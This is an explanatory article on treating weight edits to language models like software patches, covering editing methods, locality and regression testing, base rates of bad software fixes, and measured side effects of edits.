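# Treating model weight edits like software patches and testing them for regressions

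## What a weight edit is and how it resembles a software patch

A weight edit is a change to some of the numbers inside a trained AI model, meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest as it was. Developers can use them to correct outdated facts or remove harmful behaviour from a model that people already use. An edit resembles a software patch, a small change that a vendor ships to correct a fault in a program its customers already run. Patches sometimes break things that used to work. To catch this damage, software engineers work out what a change can affect, rerun stored tests, and release the new version to a few users before the rest. Anyone approving an edited model needs to know how far these practices apply to neural networks, which lack much of the structure that the practices rely on.

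### Weights, and why a developer might edit them

A large language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word or fragment of a word should come next. It computes each estimate through a long series of calculations, mostly multiplications by large tables of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm processes an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the estimates. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and no programmer chose their values.

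Suppose users then discover a flaw. The developer could train the model again on corrected data, but *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) describes the cost as prohibitive. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples, is cheaper, but according to the same paper it makes a model lose much of its earlier knowledge, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Editing is meant to avoid both the cost and the forgetting. *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) presents it as appealing because it requires neither extensive computation nor a large collection of new examples. It can also be quick, which matters when a harmful behaviour is already reaching users and the next full model is months away. A safety edit is a weight edit that aims to remove or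 prevent a harmful behaviour.

### The main kinds of edit

The kind of weight edit that looks most precise changes one matrix in one layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. A GPT model continues the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". To find where that answer came from, they garbled the landmark's name inside the model, then restored internal values one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Apart from values just before the answer, the decisive ones were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Changing a single matrix in one of those layers was enough to make the model answer "Paris" instead. Their method, ROME, makes a rank-one change, meaning the whole change is the product of one column of numbers and one row. The column and row contain far fewer numbers than the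 matrix, but their product generally shifts every number in it slightly. A successor, MEMIT, spreads many edits over several layers.

ROME needs a fact with a subject and an answer. Low-rank fine-tuning is more flexible, since it learns from any examples of wanted replies. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze an original matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change:

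$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A square matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, a size that occurs in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, $B$ has only four columns and $A$ only four rows, so together they hold about 98,000. For GPT-3, the stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The developer can add the product of $B$ and $A$ to the frozen weights before use, a step that *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes as part of the standard method. The adaptation is then an ordinary weight edit, and the model runs as fast as it did before.

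Unlearning, by contrast, names a goal, and a developer may pursue it with a low-rank update or with some other change to the weights. The aim is to remove the influence of particular data, facts or abilities. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the strict standard for training data: the procedure must yield the same distribution of models as training from scratch without the unwanted records. Checking that on a large model would require the very retraining the developer hoped to avoid, so most methods settle for minimising a weighted sum,

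$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega$$

in which $L_f$ penalises what remains of the target, $L_r$ penalises errors on material the model should keep, and the optional term $\Omega$ penalises distance from the old weights. The developer picks the three multipliers, and with them how much damage elsewhere to accept for a more thorough removal.

### Fixes that leave the weights alone

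Many fixes leave the weights unchanged. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation. A learned prefix occupies the same position but consists of numbers tuned in training instead of readable words; Hu and colleagues point out that it takes up part of the model's limited input length. An output filter is a separate program that inspects each reply and blocks some of them. Surveys such as *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) similarly divide editing methods into those that modify a model's parameters and those that preserve them. SERAC, one of the preserving methods, stores corrections outside the model and uses a classifier to decide whether the original model or a small second model should answer each question.

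*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards institute NIST, lists alternatives to patching software, such as disabling the vulnerable feature or putting a firewall in front of it. It adds that only a patch, update or upgrade can eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing functionality. The case for weight edits having the same advantage over prompts and filters is weaker. Xu and colleagues distinguish removal from behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the underlying influence recoverable. They warn that changing parameters does not by itself establish removal, so a weight edit may only suppress an output, as a filter does.

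### Patches, regressions and regression suites

NIST's definition of patching includes changes that add new capabilities. For the comparison with safety edits, a patch is only a small change shipped to correct a fault in software already in use. A side effect is any change in behaviour, good or bad, that the edit was not meant to cause. A regression is an unwelcome side effect in which something that worked before the change no longer works after it.

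Engineers find regressions by rerunning a stored set of tests, called a regression suite, after each change. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, in a glossary entry on imbus' *regression testing* page, describes the purpose as detecting defects "introduced or uncovered in unchanged areas of the software". This description depends on the software having unchanged areas that someone can identify.

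For a language model, each test in the suite pairs a prompt with an expected reply. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite that draws on core workflows and past failures and runs automatically whenever the model version changes. The comparison with earlier results covers newly broken constraints, such as a factual error or a weakened refusal, but not mere differences in wording. A failed test still means less than it would in ordinary software. *CASPER* (2026) notes that one failure in a conventional suite reliably indicates a fault, whereas software containing a language model needs a broader definition of failure. One recommended approach is to divide the suite into slices, groups of related prompts whose results testers judge together.

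### Reliability, generality and locality

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formulas for the three measures researchers use to score an edit. In these formulas, $f_\theta(x)$ is the old model's most probable answer to a prompt $x$, and $f_{\theta_e}(x)$ is the edited model's. A prompt that the edit targets is $x_e$, and the answer the developer wants is $y_e$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average.

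Reliability is the share of targeted prompts on which the edited model's most probable answer is the wanted one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x_e,\,y_e)}\ \mathbf{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x_e) = y_e\}$$

Generality, which many papers call generalization, applies the same test to a neighbourhood $N$ of equivalent prompts, for instance rewordings that the edit never used:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',\,y')\in N(x_e,\,y_e)}\ \mathbf{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x') = y'\}$$

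Locality is the degree to which the edited model behaves as before on unrelated inputs, the out-of-scope set $O$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in O}\ \mathbf{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x)\}$$

An edit can score very well on reliability and generality and still be useless. Yao and colleagues inserted counterfactual statements into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Fine-tuning a single layer scored 99.9% on reliability and 97.5% on generality but only 1.0% on locality, meaning that nearly all of the unrelated answers in the test changed too. On the same data, ROME scored 99.8% on reliability, 86.6% on generality and 93.6% on locality.

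Locality is the measure closest to a regression test, but it can be defined in several ways. Earlier work often compared accuracy on unrelated questions before and after the edit. Wan and colleagues object that the models got fewer than 30% of those questions right before the edit, so the comparison misses any change from one wrong answer to another. Such changes can matter for safety because some wrong answers are far more dangerous than others. Checking only whether the top answer stayed the same also misses changes in its probability. Suppose the old model gave its top answer a probability of 90% and the edited model gives the same answer 60%. The top answer is unchanged, but the edited model will say something else in 40% of replies if it samples from those probabilities. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) therefore measures locality by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero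 when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. With only two possible answers, the divergence in this example is about 0.23. Whichever measure a tester uses, $O$ contains practically everything anyone might type, so a locality score describes only the sample of prompts the tester collected.

### What makes the comparison attractive

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, made a full case for treating models like software in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, published in Communications of the ACM. He complained that developers never update pretrained models after release, so people use them as they are until a better one comes along. He observes that if Python had stayed frozen after its first release, it would lack Boolean variables, Unicode and thousands of bug fixes. He wants communities to improve models the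 way they improve open-source code, with small updates that require little data to be sent, ways of merging several contributors' work, and tests before maintainers accept a change. Users would know from the version number what to expect. A "patch release" would modify only a model's parameters, perhaps a small subset of them, and would guarantee no significant loss of performance on the tasks the model supports. A minor release could change the architecture while keeping most of the parameters, and a major release could replace the model outright. Raffel and Kandpal presented a tool along these lines in *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*.

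Weight edits meet some of these conditions fairly well. The difference between versions can be small enough to store and inspect separately, as with LoRA's 35 megabytes. If the developer keeps the old file, a tester can give both models the same prompt and compare the results, and the developer can return users to the earlier model. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting $BA$ also recovers the old weights, but keeping the file avoids rounding errors. An edit also has a stated purpose, while a new training run usually has none or only a vague one.

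These advantages belong to whoever holds the weights. A company that rents a model over the internet may have none of them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes hosted models that providers keep updating without explicitly changing the version. Raffel's description of models as frozen after release no longer fits such hosted models.

### What strains it

The guarantee in Raffel's patch release is hard to meet. Programmers divide software into modules with narrow connections between them, so an engineer can often argue that a change in one place cannot affect another. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) warns that machine learning erodes these boundaries. For example, if a model has inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$, and it adapts to a change in the typical values of $x_1$, the weight it gives to each of the other $n-1$ inputs may change as well.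 The paper calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and also applies it to training settings, the choice of data and "essentially every other possible tweak".

Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Google, were writing about prediction systems that are retrained after a change. A weight edit keeps all the other weights fixed, so no such relearning occurs. But practically every prompt still passes through the edited matrix, whatever its subject, and the result may be slightly different. ROME's locality of 93.6% suggests that "everything" is too strong a word for what happens to the answers. Still, before testing, a developer can't assume that the chemistry answers are safe because the edit concerned geography. Sculley and colleagues suggested monitoring predictions for changes as they occur, with separate metrics for different slices of the data.

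There is also no specification that gives the right output for each input. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many different models can fit the edited examples perfectly and still disagree on every prompt outside them. Which of those models an edit produces depends on the editing algorithm and on poorly understood properties of the original network. For example, after MEMIT changed one fact about a subject, three models ranked the new answer above the correct one on 70 to 75% of questions about a different fact concerning the same subject. The models had learned something closer to "when this name appears, give this answer" than the intended "for this question, give this answer".

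Finally, the behaviour that developers care about comes in degrees. Raffel quotes the software researcher Christian Kästner, who says the challenge is to evaluate whether a model is "acceptable", not whether it is "correct". A program that adds up an invoice wrongly has a bug, but it is less clear whether a model has one if it hedges a little less than it did last week.

### A hypothetical case: drug doses for children

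A developer might find that its public chat model answers questions about medicines too readily. For example, a parent writes that a two-year-old has a fever and asks how much of a common painkiller to give. The model replies in a confident tone with a dose in millilitres, without asking the child's weight or the strength of the syrup. The developer decides on a safety edit that should make the model decline to state a dose for a child, briefly explain why, and refer the parent to the package leaflet, a pharmacist or a doctor.

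It is reasonable to worry about this flaw. Children's doses depend on weight, age and maturation, and *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) reports that medication errors are about as frequent in children as in adults but have substantially greater potential to harm children. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether four AI tools could find errors in 60 paediatric prescriptions. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and all four were right in both test languages on only 23 of the 60. A confident tone was therefore not a reliable sign of a correct dose in 2025, although checking a prescription is a different task from advising a parent, and newer models may do better.

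Deleting the model's facts about doses would be a poor way to do it. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* discusses a similar case, in which a developer scrambles everything a chatbot knows about poisonous mushrooms. It argues that a single association left unedited could leak, and that a user could paste the missing information back into the conversation. A parent could likewise paste in dose information from a leaflet. The edit should therefore change how the model answers, and the developer's examples have to show the intended way of answering.

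Reliability measures whether the model now declines on the prompts used in the edit. Generality measures whether it also declines when the prompt involves another drug or language, a child's age mentioned ten messages earlier, or a request for "half the adult amount". Locality measures whether the edit leaves other answers intact, including adult doses, arithmetic with milligrams, explanations of why children need smaller doses, and advice to call for emergency help when a toddler has swallowed tablets. An unhelpful answer in that last case could do more harm than the original flaw. The formulas for these measures also need adapting, because a chat model can decline in thousands of acceptable wordings and someone has to judge whether a reply still amounts to a confident dose.

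Some prompts don't clearly belong with either the behavior the edit should change or the behavior it should preserve. For example, a nurse on a children's ward may ask the model to check a dose calculation. Researchers have studied this use. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with 101 nurses on dose calculations. If the edited model refuses the nurse's request, the developer may count the refusal as the edit working or as a regression, and neither the weights nor the edit request determines which is right. The developer has to decide before looking at the test results, because the results will otherwise tend to determine the choice.

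## How often software fixes introduce new faults

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were incorrect and affected end users. Almost half of the mistakes were serious, meaning they could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems, according to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post summarising the study.

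These percentages are base rates of bad fixes, meaning the shares of fixes that turn out to be wrong or incomplete, or that cause a new fault. Other estimates vary from about 4% to about 40%, largely because researchers count different things.

### Incomplete fixes and new faults

A fix can miss some of the inputs that trigger a bug, and it can break something that used to work. Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, measure these failures separately. Suppose that $I$ contains every input a program accepts and $T$ contains the inputs that trigger the bug. The coverage of a fix is the part of $T$ that the fixed program handles correctly. Its disruption is the set of inputs outside $T$ for which the fixed program's output, $P_f(i)$, differs from the correct output, $P_o(i)$:

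$$B_f = \{\, i \in I \setminus T : P_f(i) \neq P_o(i) \,\}$$

An ideal fix covers all of $T$ and leaves $B_f$ empty. (The distinction between generality and locality in weight edits is much the same.) Nobody has a complete list of correct outputs, so Gu and colleagues estimate disruption by running the fixed program on the project's regression suite and some random inputs.

The first two attempts to repair a fault in Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript code, failed in different ways. JavaScript programmers can define a special method that runs whenever a script calls a method that doesn't exist, but Rhino did not support this. The first fix added the feature but did not handle one kind of call. The programmer admitted in a comment to having "no idea" what to do about it. The second fix handled that kind of call but failed the regression tests. The third, less than 100 lines long, worked.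 The three attempts took three months.

To find out how common such failures are, Gu and colleagues read developers' comments on reopened bug reports from Rhino and two other projects, Ant and AspectJ. Bad fixes caused 66% to 80% of the reopenings, depending on the project. Their best-known figure, that bad fixes make up as much as 9% of all bugs, comes from 31,201 reports in the wider Apache database. It combines 1,977 bad fixes with 830 duplicate reports of them, and without the duplicates the share is 6.3%. Both percentages are shares of all bugs, including some that developers never fixed, so the share of fixes that were bad is probably higher. The count also excludes any bad fix that did not lead someone to reopen the original report.

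Separate estimates exist for how often security patches are incomplete and how often they introduce new errors. In one large collection of open-source vulnerabilities, 22.0% had more than one associated commit (a recorded set of changes to the code). Some of these were single fixes that developers had split into pieces and delivered within a day. Excluding them left 14.2% of the vulnerabilities, from which researchers examined a random sample of 50 by hand. The initial fix was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced a new error in 17, with four cases having both problems. Scaled up to the whole collection, about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced a new error. About 11% had at least one of these problems. The sample is small enough that the 5% could easily be 3% or 7%. The true rates may also be higher, because the search found only later commits whose descriptions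 mentioned the vulnerability or the earlier fix.

When a fix is incomplete, it is often because the programmer overlooked similar code elsewhere. Copying code also copies its faults. Yue, Meng and Wang found in *A Characterization Study of Repeated Bug Fixes* that the fixes for 15% to 20% of bugs in Firefox, LibreOffice and the Eclipse Java tools made the same or a similar change in more than one place. Only 29% of these repeated changes in Firefox and 36% in LibreOffice went into a single patch. Some developers may have split the work deliberately, but others probably found the remaining places later.

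*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) likewise lists neglect of similar modules among three common causes of incomplete fixes. The other two are developers being misled by the superficial symptoms of a crash and fixes that contain new logic errors. Its detection algorithm uses patterns from past fixes to search for similar code that still needs fixing, and it found one new incomplete fix and one that had remained hidden.

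### What makes a fix more likely to fail

The rate is much higher for concurrency bugs, which occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another. For example, two processes may read the same bank balance, each add a deposit, and each write back a total that omits the other's deposit. In the operating systems that Yin and colleagues studied, 39% of fixes for such bugs were incorrect. A programmer might add a lock, which makes one process wait while the other finishes. But if each process holds a lock that the other needs, both wait forever. These failures depend on timing, so an incorrect fix can pass the same test many times.

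Unfamiliar code may be another cause. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before. This doesn't show that developers new to a file make worse fixes, since they may also have written 27% of the correct ones. Still, the study concluded that the developers and reviewers of incorrect fixes usually knew too little about the code. Deadlines also lead to faulty fixes. According to *Incorrect bug fixes*, developers under deadline concentrate on the reported bug and often don't check for other places that need the same change. Testers concentrate on showing that the fix works and have too little time for thorough regression testing.

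Larger changes are also riskier. In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry tested an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. They studied one subsystem of a Lucent Technologies telephone switching system, with nearly two million lines of code and 72,258 recorded changes to individual files. They counted a change as erroneous if a later bug fix altered the same lines. By that measure, less than 4% of one-line changes introduced an error (about 2% of insertions and nearly 5% of modifications), compared with nearly 50% of changes of more than 500 lines.

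Purushothaman and Perry also concluded that roughly 40% of bug fixes introduced further bugs, well above the other estimates. The chart behind this number covers only lines that developers changed more than once, so the 40% may be a share of the fixes that were later revised. The share of all fixes would then be lower. Their result for one-line changes is more useful, although it covers new features and other changes as well as fixes. It also comes from a project that inspected its code carefully, and they suggest that these inspections may explain why the rate was so far below 50%.

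AI-written fixes can fail in the same ways. In 2026, the password-manager company 1Password tested language models on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities that required complex fixes. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* reports that 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw without materially changing the application's behaviour or weakening its security. The other 74% should not be compared with the rates above, because they include patches that left the flaw in place, which a developer might well notice before release, and because some of the prompts contained inaccurate information. A fair comparison would need people to attempt the same six fixes under the same conditions.

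### Where the 7% figure comes from

Capers Jones, a consultant who spent decades collecting data on software projects, states in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* that about 7% of bug repairs in the United States introduce new bugs. According to Jones, the rate can be a fraction of 1% for a top engineer working on simple code and can exceed 25% for a novice repairing a complex, error-prone module. Jones also describes a lawsuit over a financial package in which the vendor's first four attempts to fix a bug failed and each added new bugs. The fifth attempt worked, nine months after the first, but by then the customer had restated its accounts for earlier years.

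The 7% is hard to check. A slide quoted by DevelopSense, a software-testing consultancy, lists Jones's sources as about 600 client companies, 30 government and military groups and 12,000 projects, along with observations from more than a dozen lawsuits. That would be a far larger sample than in any of the academic studies. However, DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* found that Jones's table of average defect counts was identical in presentations from 2000 to 2013, although several had titles promising that year's state of the art. Jones's books also changed the definition of the main quantity from the number of defects found to the "probable" number. Jones acknowledged in one of them that the data were biased, because very few companies track defects precisely enough.

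This criticism applies to the whole table and does not show that 7% is wrong. The figure is close to the estimates for Apache bugs and security patches, although those measure somewhat different things. The 7% figure is best treated as an experienced consultant's estimate, and Jones's range, from under 1% to over 25%, is probably more useful to a developer than the average.

### Chains of regressions in Linux

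A fix for one regression can cause another, and fixing that one can cause a third. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) looked for such sequences among 1,579 regression bugs from 57 versions of the Linux kernel. They drew a network with an arrow from each bug to the commit that fixed it, and from each commit to any bug it introduced. A chain is a path through this network that contains at least two bugs and a commit that fixed one and caused the other.

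One chain of faults began with a crash in the driver for some Intel graphics chips. The driver was reading past the end of a table that maps graphics memory, so developers restricted it to the valid range. This worked on those chips, but the new code failed to detect the table's size on an older model. The fix for the older model caused a third fault. The driver's main developer wrote of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Resolving all three bugs took 290 days from the first report.

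Of the 1,542 fixing commits in the data, 60 (about 3.9%) fixed one regression but introduced another in the collection. The 3.9% is a minimum because Xiao and colleagues could not identify the cause of every bug, and it excludes fixes that were only incomplete. The 60 commits linked 133 bugs, or 8.4% of the total, into 100 chains. There are more chains than commits because chains can branch and share commits.

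Chains were uncommon, but in one version of Linux their bugs took 2.4 times as long to resolve as isolated regressions and drew 2.8 times as many comments. These times run from report to resolution, so they include periods when nobody was working on the bug. In 71% of chains, the first bug took the longest to fix, which suggests that a difficult fix is a warning sign of further regressions.

Of the bugs on chains, 85.8% were in code that deals closely with hardware, such as device drivers and power management. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to missing regression tests, because a developer with a few test machines can't confirm that a change works on every computer that runs Linux. The National Academies Press warns that software under development often doesn't improve steadily because corrections add defects, so a leading statistical model for forecasting reliability often gives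 poor guidance.

### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

To check whether a fix caused a later bug, many researchers use SZZ, an algorithm that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller proposed in 2005. It finds the commit that fixed the bug, usually by searching for the bug's number in the project's history. It then looks up the earlier commit that last wrote the lines this one changed or deleted, and labels that earlier commit as the cause.

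The SZZ method assumes that the lines a developer changed to fix a bug are the lines that introduced it. In *How Bugs Are Born*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues checked this by working out by hand how 116 bugs had arisen in two open-source projects, ElasticSearch and Nova. Some of the bugs were not introduced by any commit. For example, ElasticSearch's code for downloading plugins from GitHub worked for about seven months, until GitHub changed its interface. Developers then had to change that code, so SZZ would have identified the commit that added it as the source of the bug, although the code was correct when it was written. SZZ also cannot trace a bug whose fix only adds lines.

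Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues then compared four versions of SZZ with their own findings. They scored each version by its precision $P$, the share of the commits it blamed that really were causes, and its recall $R$, the share of real causes that it found. The F-score combines the two:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect method would score 1. The four versions scored between 0.44 and 0.77, and true positives never exceeded 63%.

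Errors of this size can push a base rate in either direction. If $r$ is the true share of fixes that caused a later bug, tracing will correctly flag a share $rR$ of all fixes. Those correct flags make up only a fraction $P$ of everything flagged, so the estimated rate is

$$\hat r = r\,\frac{R}{P}$$

If 10% of fixes actually introduce faults, a researcher whose method for identifying them has a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5 would report 16%. If precision and recall were equal, the errors would cancel and the reported rate would be correct. But the list of bad fixes would still include some good ones and miss some bad ones, so any conclusions about what bad fixes have in common might be wrong.

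The studies differ in how much they depend on such tracing. Purushothaman and Perry relied entirely on the same assumption about altered lines. They acknowledged that a later fix might correct a fault older than the change they blamed, but ruled this out after looking at some sample data. Their method also misses any damage a change did elsewhere in the program. Xiao and colleagues mostly took causes from what developers wrote in bug reports, and used SZZ only to fill gaps where the fix was confined to a single file.

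### Severity, follow-up and use

Researchers also set different thresholds for what counts as a bad fix. Yin and colleagues counted incorrect fixes that had affected users, Gu and colleagues counted a fix only if someone had reopened the bug report, and Capers Jones counts any repair that contains a new defect. Jones's average is less than half the lowest rate that Yin and colleagues found, even though his lower threshold should produce a higher rate. The kind of software probably explains more of the difference, since operating systems contain a lot of difficult concurrent code. But estimates vary even for Linux alone. Wu estimates in a Northwestern University technical report that about 6% of kernel patches are incorrect.

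The number of faults found also depends on the length of follow-up. The median time to the next fix was 33 days for security patches that introduced a new error and 181.5 days for incomplete patches. Someone who stopped looking after two months would have seen most of the new errors but missed most of the incomplete fixes. Some regressions take even longer to appear. In 13% of the Linux chains, the last bug surfaced at least four major versions after the first. DevelopSense describes a company that counted the defects customers found within six months of a release. Its customers typically took 18 months to two years to install an update everywhere, and most of the bug reports arrived after the count ended.

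A fault also goes unnoticed until the software receives an input that triggers it. In *Request for links to papers about software defect densities*, Derek Jones (2020) replied to someone who remembered hearing that every eight fixes inject one new defect. He said that the probability depends on the complexity of the fix, and that any prediction made without knowing what inputs the software receives is "likely to be worthless". This may be too pessimistic about averages over many fixes, but it is a good reason not to apply another project's rate to a single fix.

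### Whether a fix is worth installing

Because some fixes are bad, a customer may be better off leaving a known fault alone. A model of this choice for large software systems, published in 1984, gave each defect its own average rate of causing problems. Most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a few defects that caused problems often and were found early in the software's life. After some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was better off waiting for a defect to cause trouble before installing the fix.

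A simplified calculation shows why. If a bad fix does about as much harm as the original problem, installing a fix in advance makes sense only when

$$\lambda t > b$$

where $\lambda$ is how often the customer would meet the defect, $t$ is how long the software will stay in use, and $b$ is the probability that the fix is bad. Suppose that a customer would meet a defect once in 200 years on average and plans to use the software for another five. The expected number of problems is 0.025, which is less than the 0.07 chance of a bad fix at Capers Jones's average rate. A defect that appears every year is clearly worth fixing. The argument is weaker for security flaws, because attackers look for them deliberately and may exploit a fault that ordinary use would almost never trigger.

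### The rates compared

The rates below have different denominators, so their order does not rank the projects by quality.

| Changes examined | What counted as bad | Rate | Conditions that raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes for post-release bugs in four operating systems (Yin and colleagues) | Incorrect, with an effect on users | At least 14.8% to 24.4% | Concurrency (39%); probably haste and unfamiliar code |
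| Linux kernel patches (Wu) | Incorrect | About 6% | |
| Bug reports in the Apache database (Gu and colleagues) | Reopened because of a bad fix | 6.3% of bugs, or 9% with duplicate reports | Overlooked inputs |
| Security patches in open-source projects | Incomplete, or caused a new error | About 7% incomplete and 5% with a new error | Similar code elsewhere |
| One-line changes to a telephone switching system (Purushothaman and Perry) | A later bug fix altered the same line | Under 4% | Size (nearly 50% above 500 lines) |
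| Bug fixes in the same system (Purushothaman and Perry) | A later bug fix altered the same lines | About 40%, possibly only of revised fixes | Size |
| Fixes for Linux regressions (Xiao and colleagues) | Caused another regression in the collection | At least 3.9% | Hardware that developers cannot test |
| Bug repairs in the United States (Capers Jones) | Contained a new bug | About 7% | Novices working on complex code (over 25%) |
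| AI-written patches for six vulnerabilities (1Password) | Left the flaw, changed behaviour or weakened security | 74% | Flaws that need complex fixes |

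## What weight edits have changed beyond their target

The measured side effects of weight edits range from almost none to the model returning an empty string for every prompt. Their severity depends largely on the editing method and on how many edits the model already has.

### The 2024 studies of general abilities

Early work mostly scored edits on reliability, generality and locality. Gu, Xu and colleagues (*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2024) instead checked whether edited models could still do other tasks. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 with four methods, then tested the models on eight tasks, including school mathematics, summarisation and dialogue. Scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. A single edit with KN, a method that alters individual neurons linked to a fact, cut LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every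 task.

Gu, Xu and colleagues attributed the side effects of editing to overfitting, meaning that the edits changed the weights more than the new facts required. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the parts of an update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. This reduced the side effects and kept over 94% of the editing performance.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested more methods and many more edits. Most methods did little harm to Llama2-7B below 20 edits. Beyond that, some degraded the model quickly, while PMET preserved its performance for hundreds of edits. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models returned empty strings or random characters whatever the prompt, which they called the "muting effect". Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, declined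 more slowly. Larger models also declined less under ROME, though size made little difference under MEMIT. Dozens of purely factual edits were enough to lower scores on tests of truthfulness and toxic text recognition.

The largest model in either study had 12 billion weights, and the methods are now several years old. Later experiments have produced quite different numbers, but they have also found damage that neither study tested for.

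### Memorised text and three levels of side effects

The same edit can look harmless in one test and harmful in another. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents OVE-MA, a method meant to stop models from reciting passages of their training data. It picks a few neurons that push the model towards the next word of a passage and changes what those neurons contribute. The method was tested on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could continue from the opening words. With at most five changes per passage, the model still reproduced 24.5% of the passages in at least one of 21 attempts. An earlier method, REVS, made about 376 changes per passage and left 32.0% recoverable.

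They measured side effects at three levels, restoring the original weights after each edit:

- The narrowest test used other sentences that needed the same words. For instance, an edit that stops the model from completing a famous line with "single" might also stop it from writing "single" where an ordinary sentence calls for it.
- A second test took random contexts and measured how far the probabilities of the next word had moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
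- The broadest test measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia text and how accurately it answered three sets of questions.

OVE-MA changed accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points on each set of questions in the broadest test. On the narrowest test, which covered the predictions closest to the edit's target, it spoiled 19.3% of those the model had previously got right, compared with 4.1% for REVS. Allowing 20 changes per passage cut recovery to 2.1% but raised the share spoiled to 53.3%. A tester who had run only the general benchmarks would have missed this damage and approved the edit.

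These results did not fully carry over to other models. On Llama2-7B, REVS recovered fewer passages than OVE-MA, but a single REVS edit lowered accuracy by four to nine points on average, depending on the question set, while OVE-MA lowered it by almost nothing. A developer therefore can't take a method's record on one model as evidence that it is safe on another.

### Edits to code models

Code provides a stricter test than factual questions because a program either runs correctly or doesn't. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Siddique and Farooq (2025) simulated a programming library renaming its functions. For example, they replaced Python's `math.sqrt` with an invented equivalent, `math.square_root`, and removed the old name from the test environment. They used five methods to teach such changes to CodeLlama-7B, CodeQwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B,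 then ran the programs the edited models wrote for 797 problems.

The study's headline figure for correct adoption of the new function, about 6% of cases, comes from CodeLlama. The other two models scored 0% and 0.3%. Almost all of CodeLlama's successes came from GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate memory and leaves the original weights unchanged. After a single edit with fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT or PMET, CodeLlama's rate of correct adoption was zero. Most programs that passed their tests avoided the new function, for example by computing a square root another way.

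About 31% of the results on unrelated problems were regressions, but this total is hard to interpret. The study attributes roughly three-quarters of the regressions to fine-tuning and GRACE, although its own table shows these methods preserving most of the earlier successes. The separate figures in that table are more useful. They give the share of unrelated problems that a model solved before a single edit and still solved afterwards:

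| Method | CodeLlama | CodeQwen | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one matrix | 93.1% | 95.4% | 84.1% |
| GRACE, largest memory | 94.2% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| PMET | 17.2% | 89.2% | 14.3% |
| ROME | 18.4% | 39.2% | 14.3% |
| MEMIT | 5.8% | 66.1% | 15.9% |

The last three methods were designed for facts with a subject and a short answer, so using them on something else may have caused part of the damage. Fine-tuning did little harm to unrelated problems, but it also failed to teach the new function, so low damage is only worth reporting alongside evidence that the edit worked.

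### Damage to connected facts

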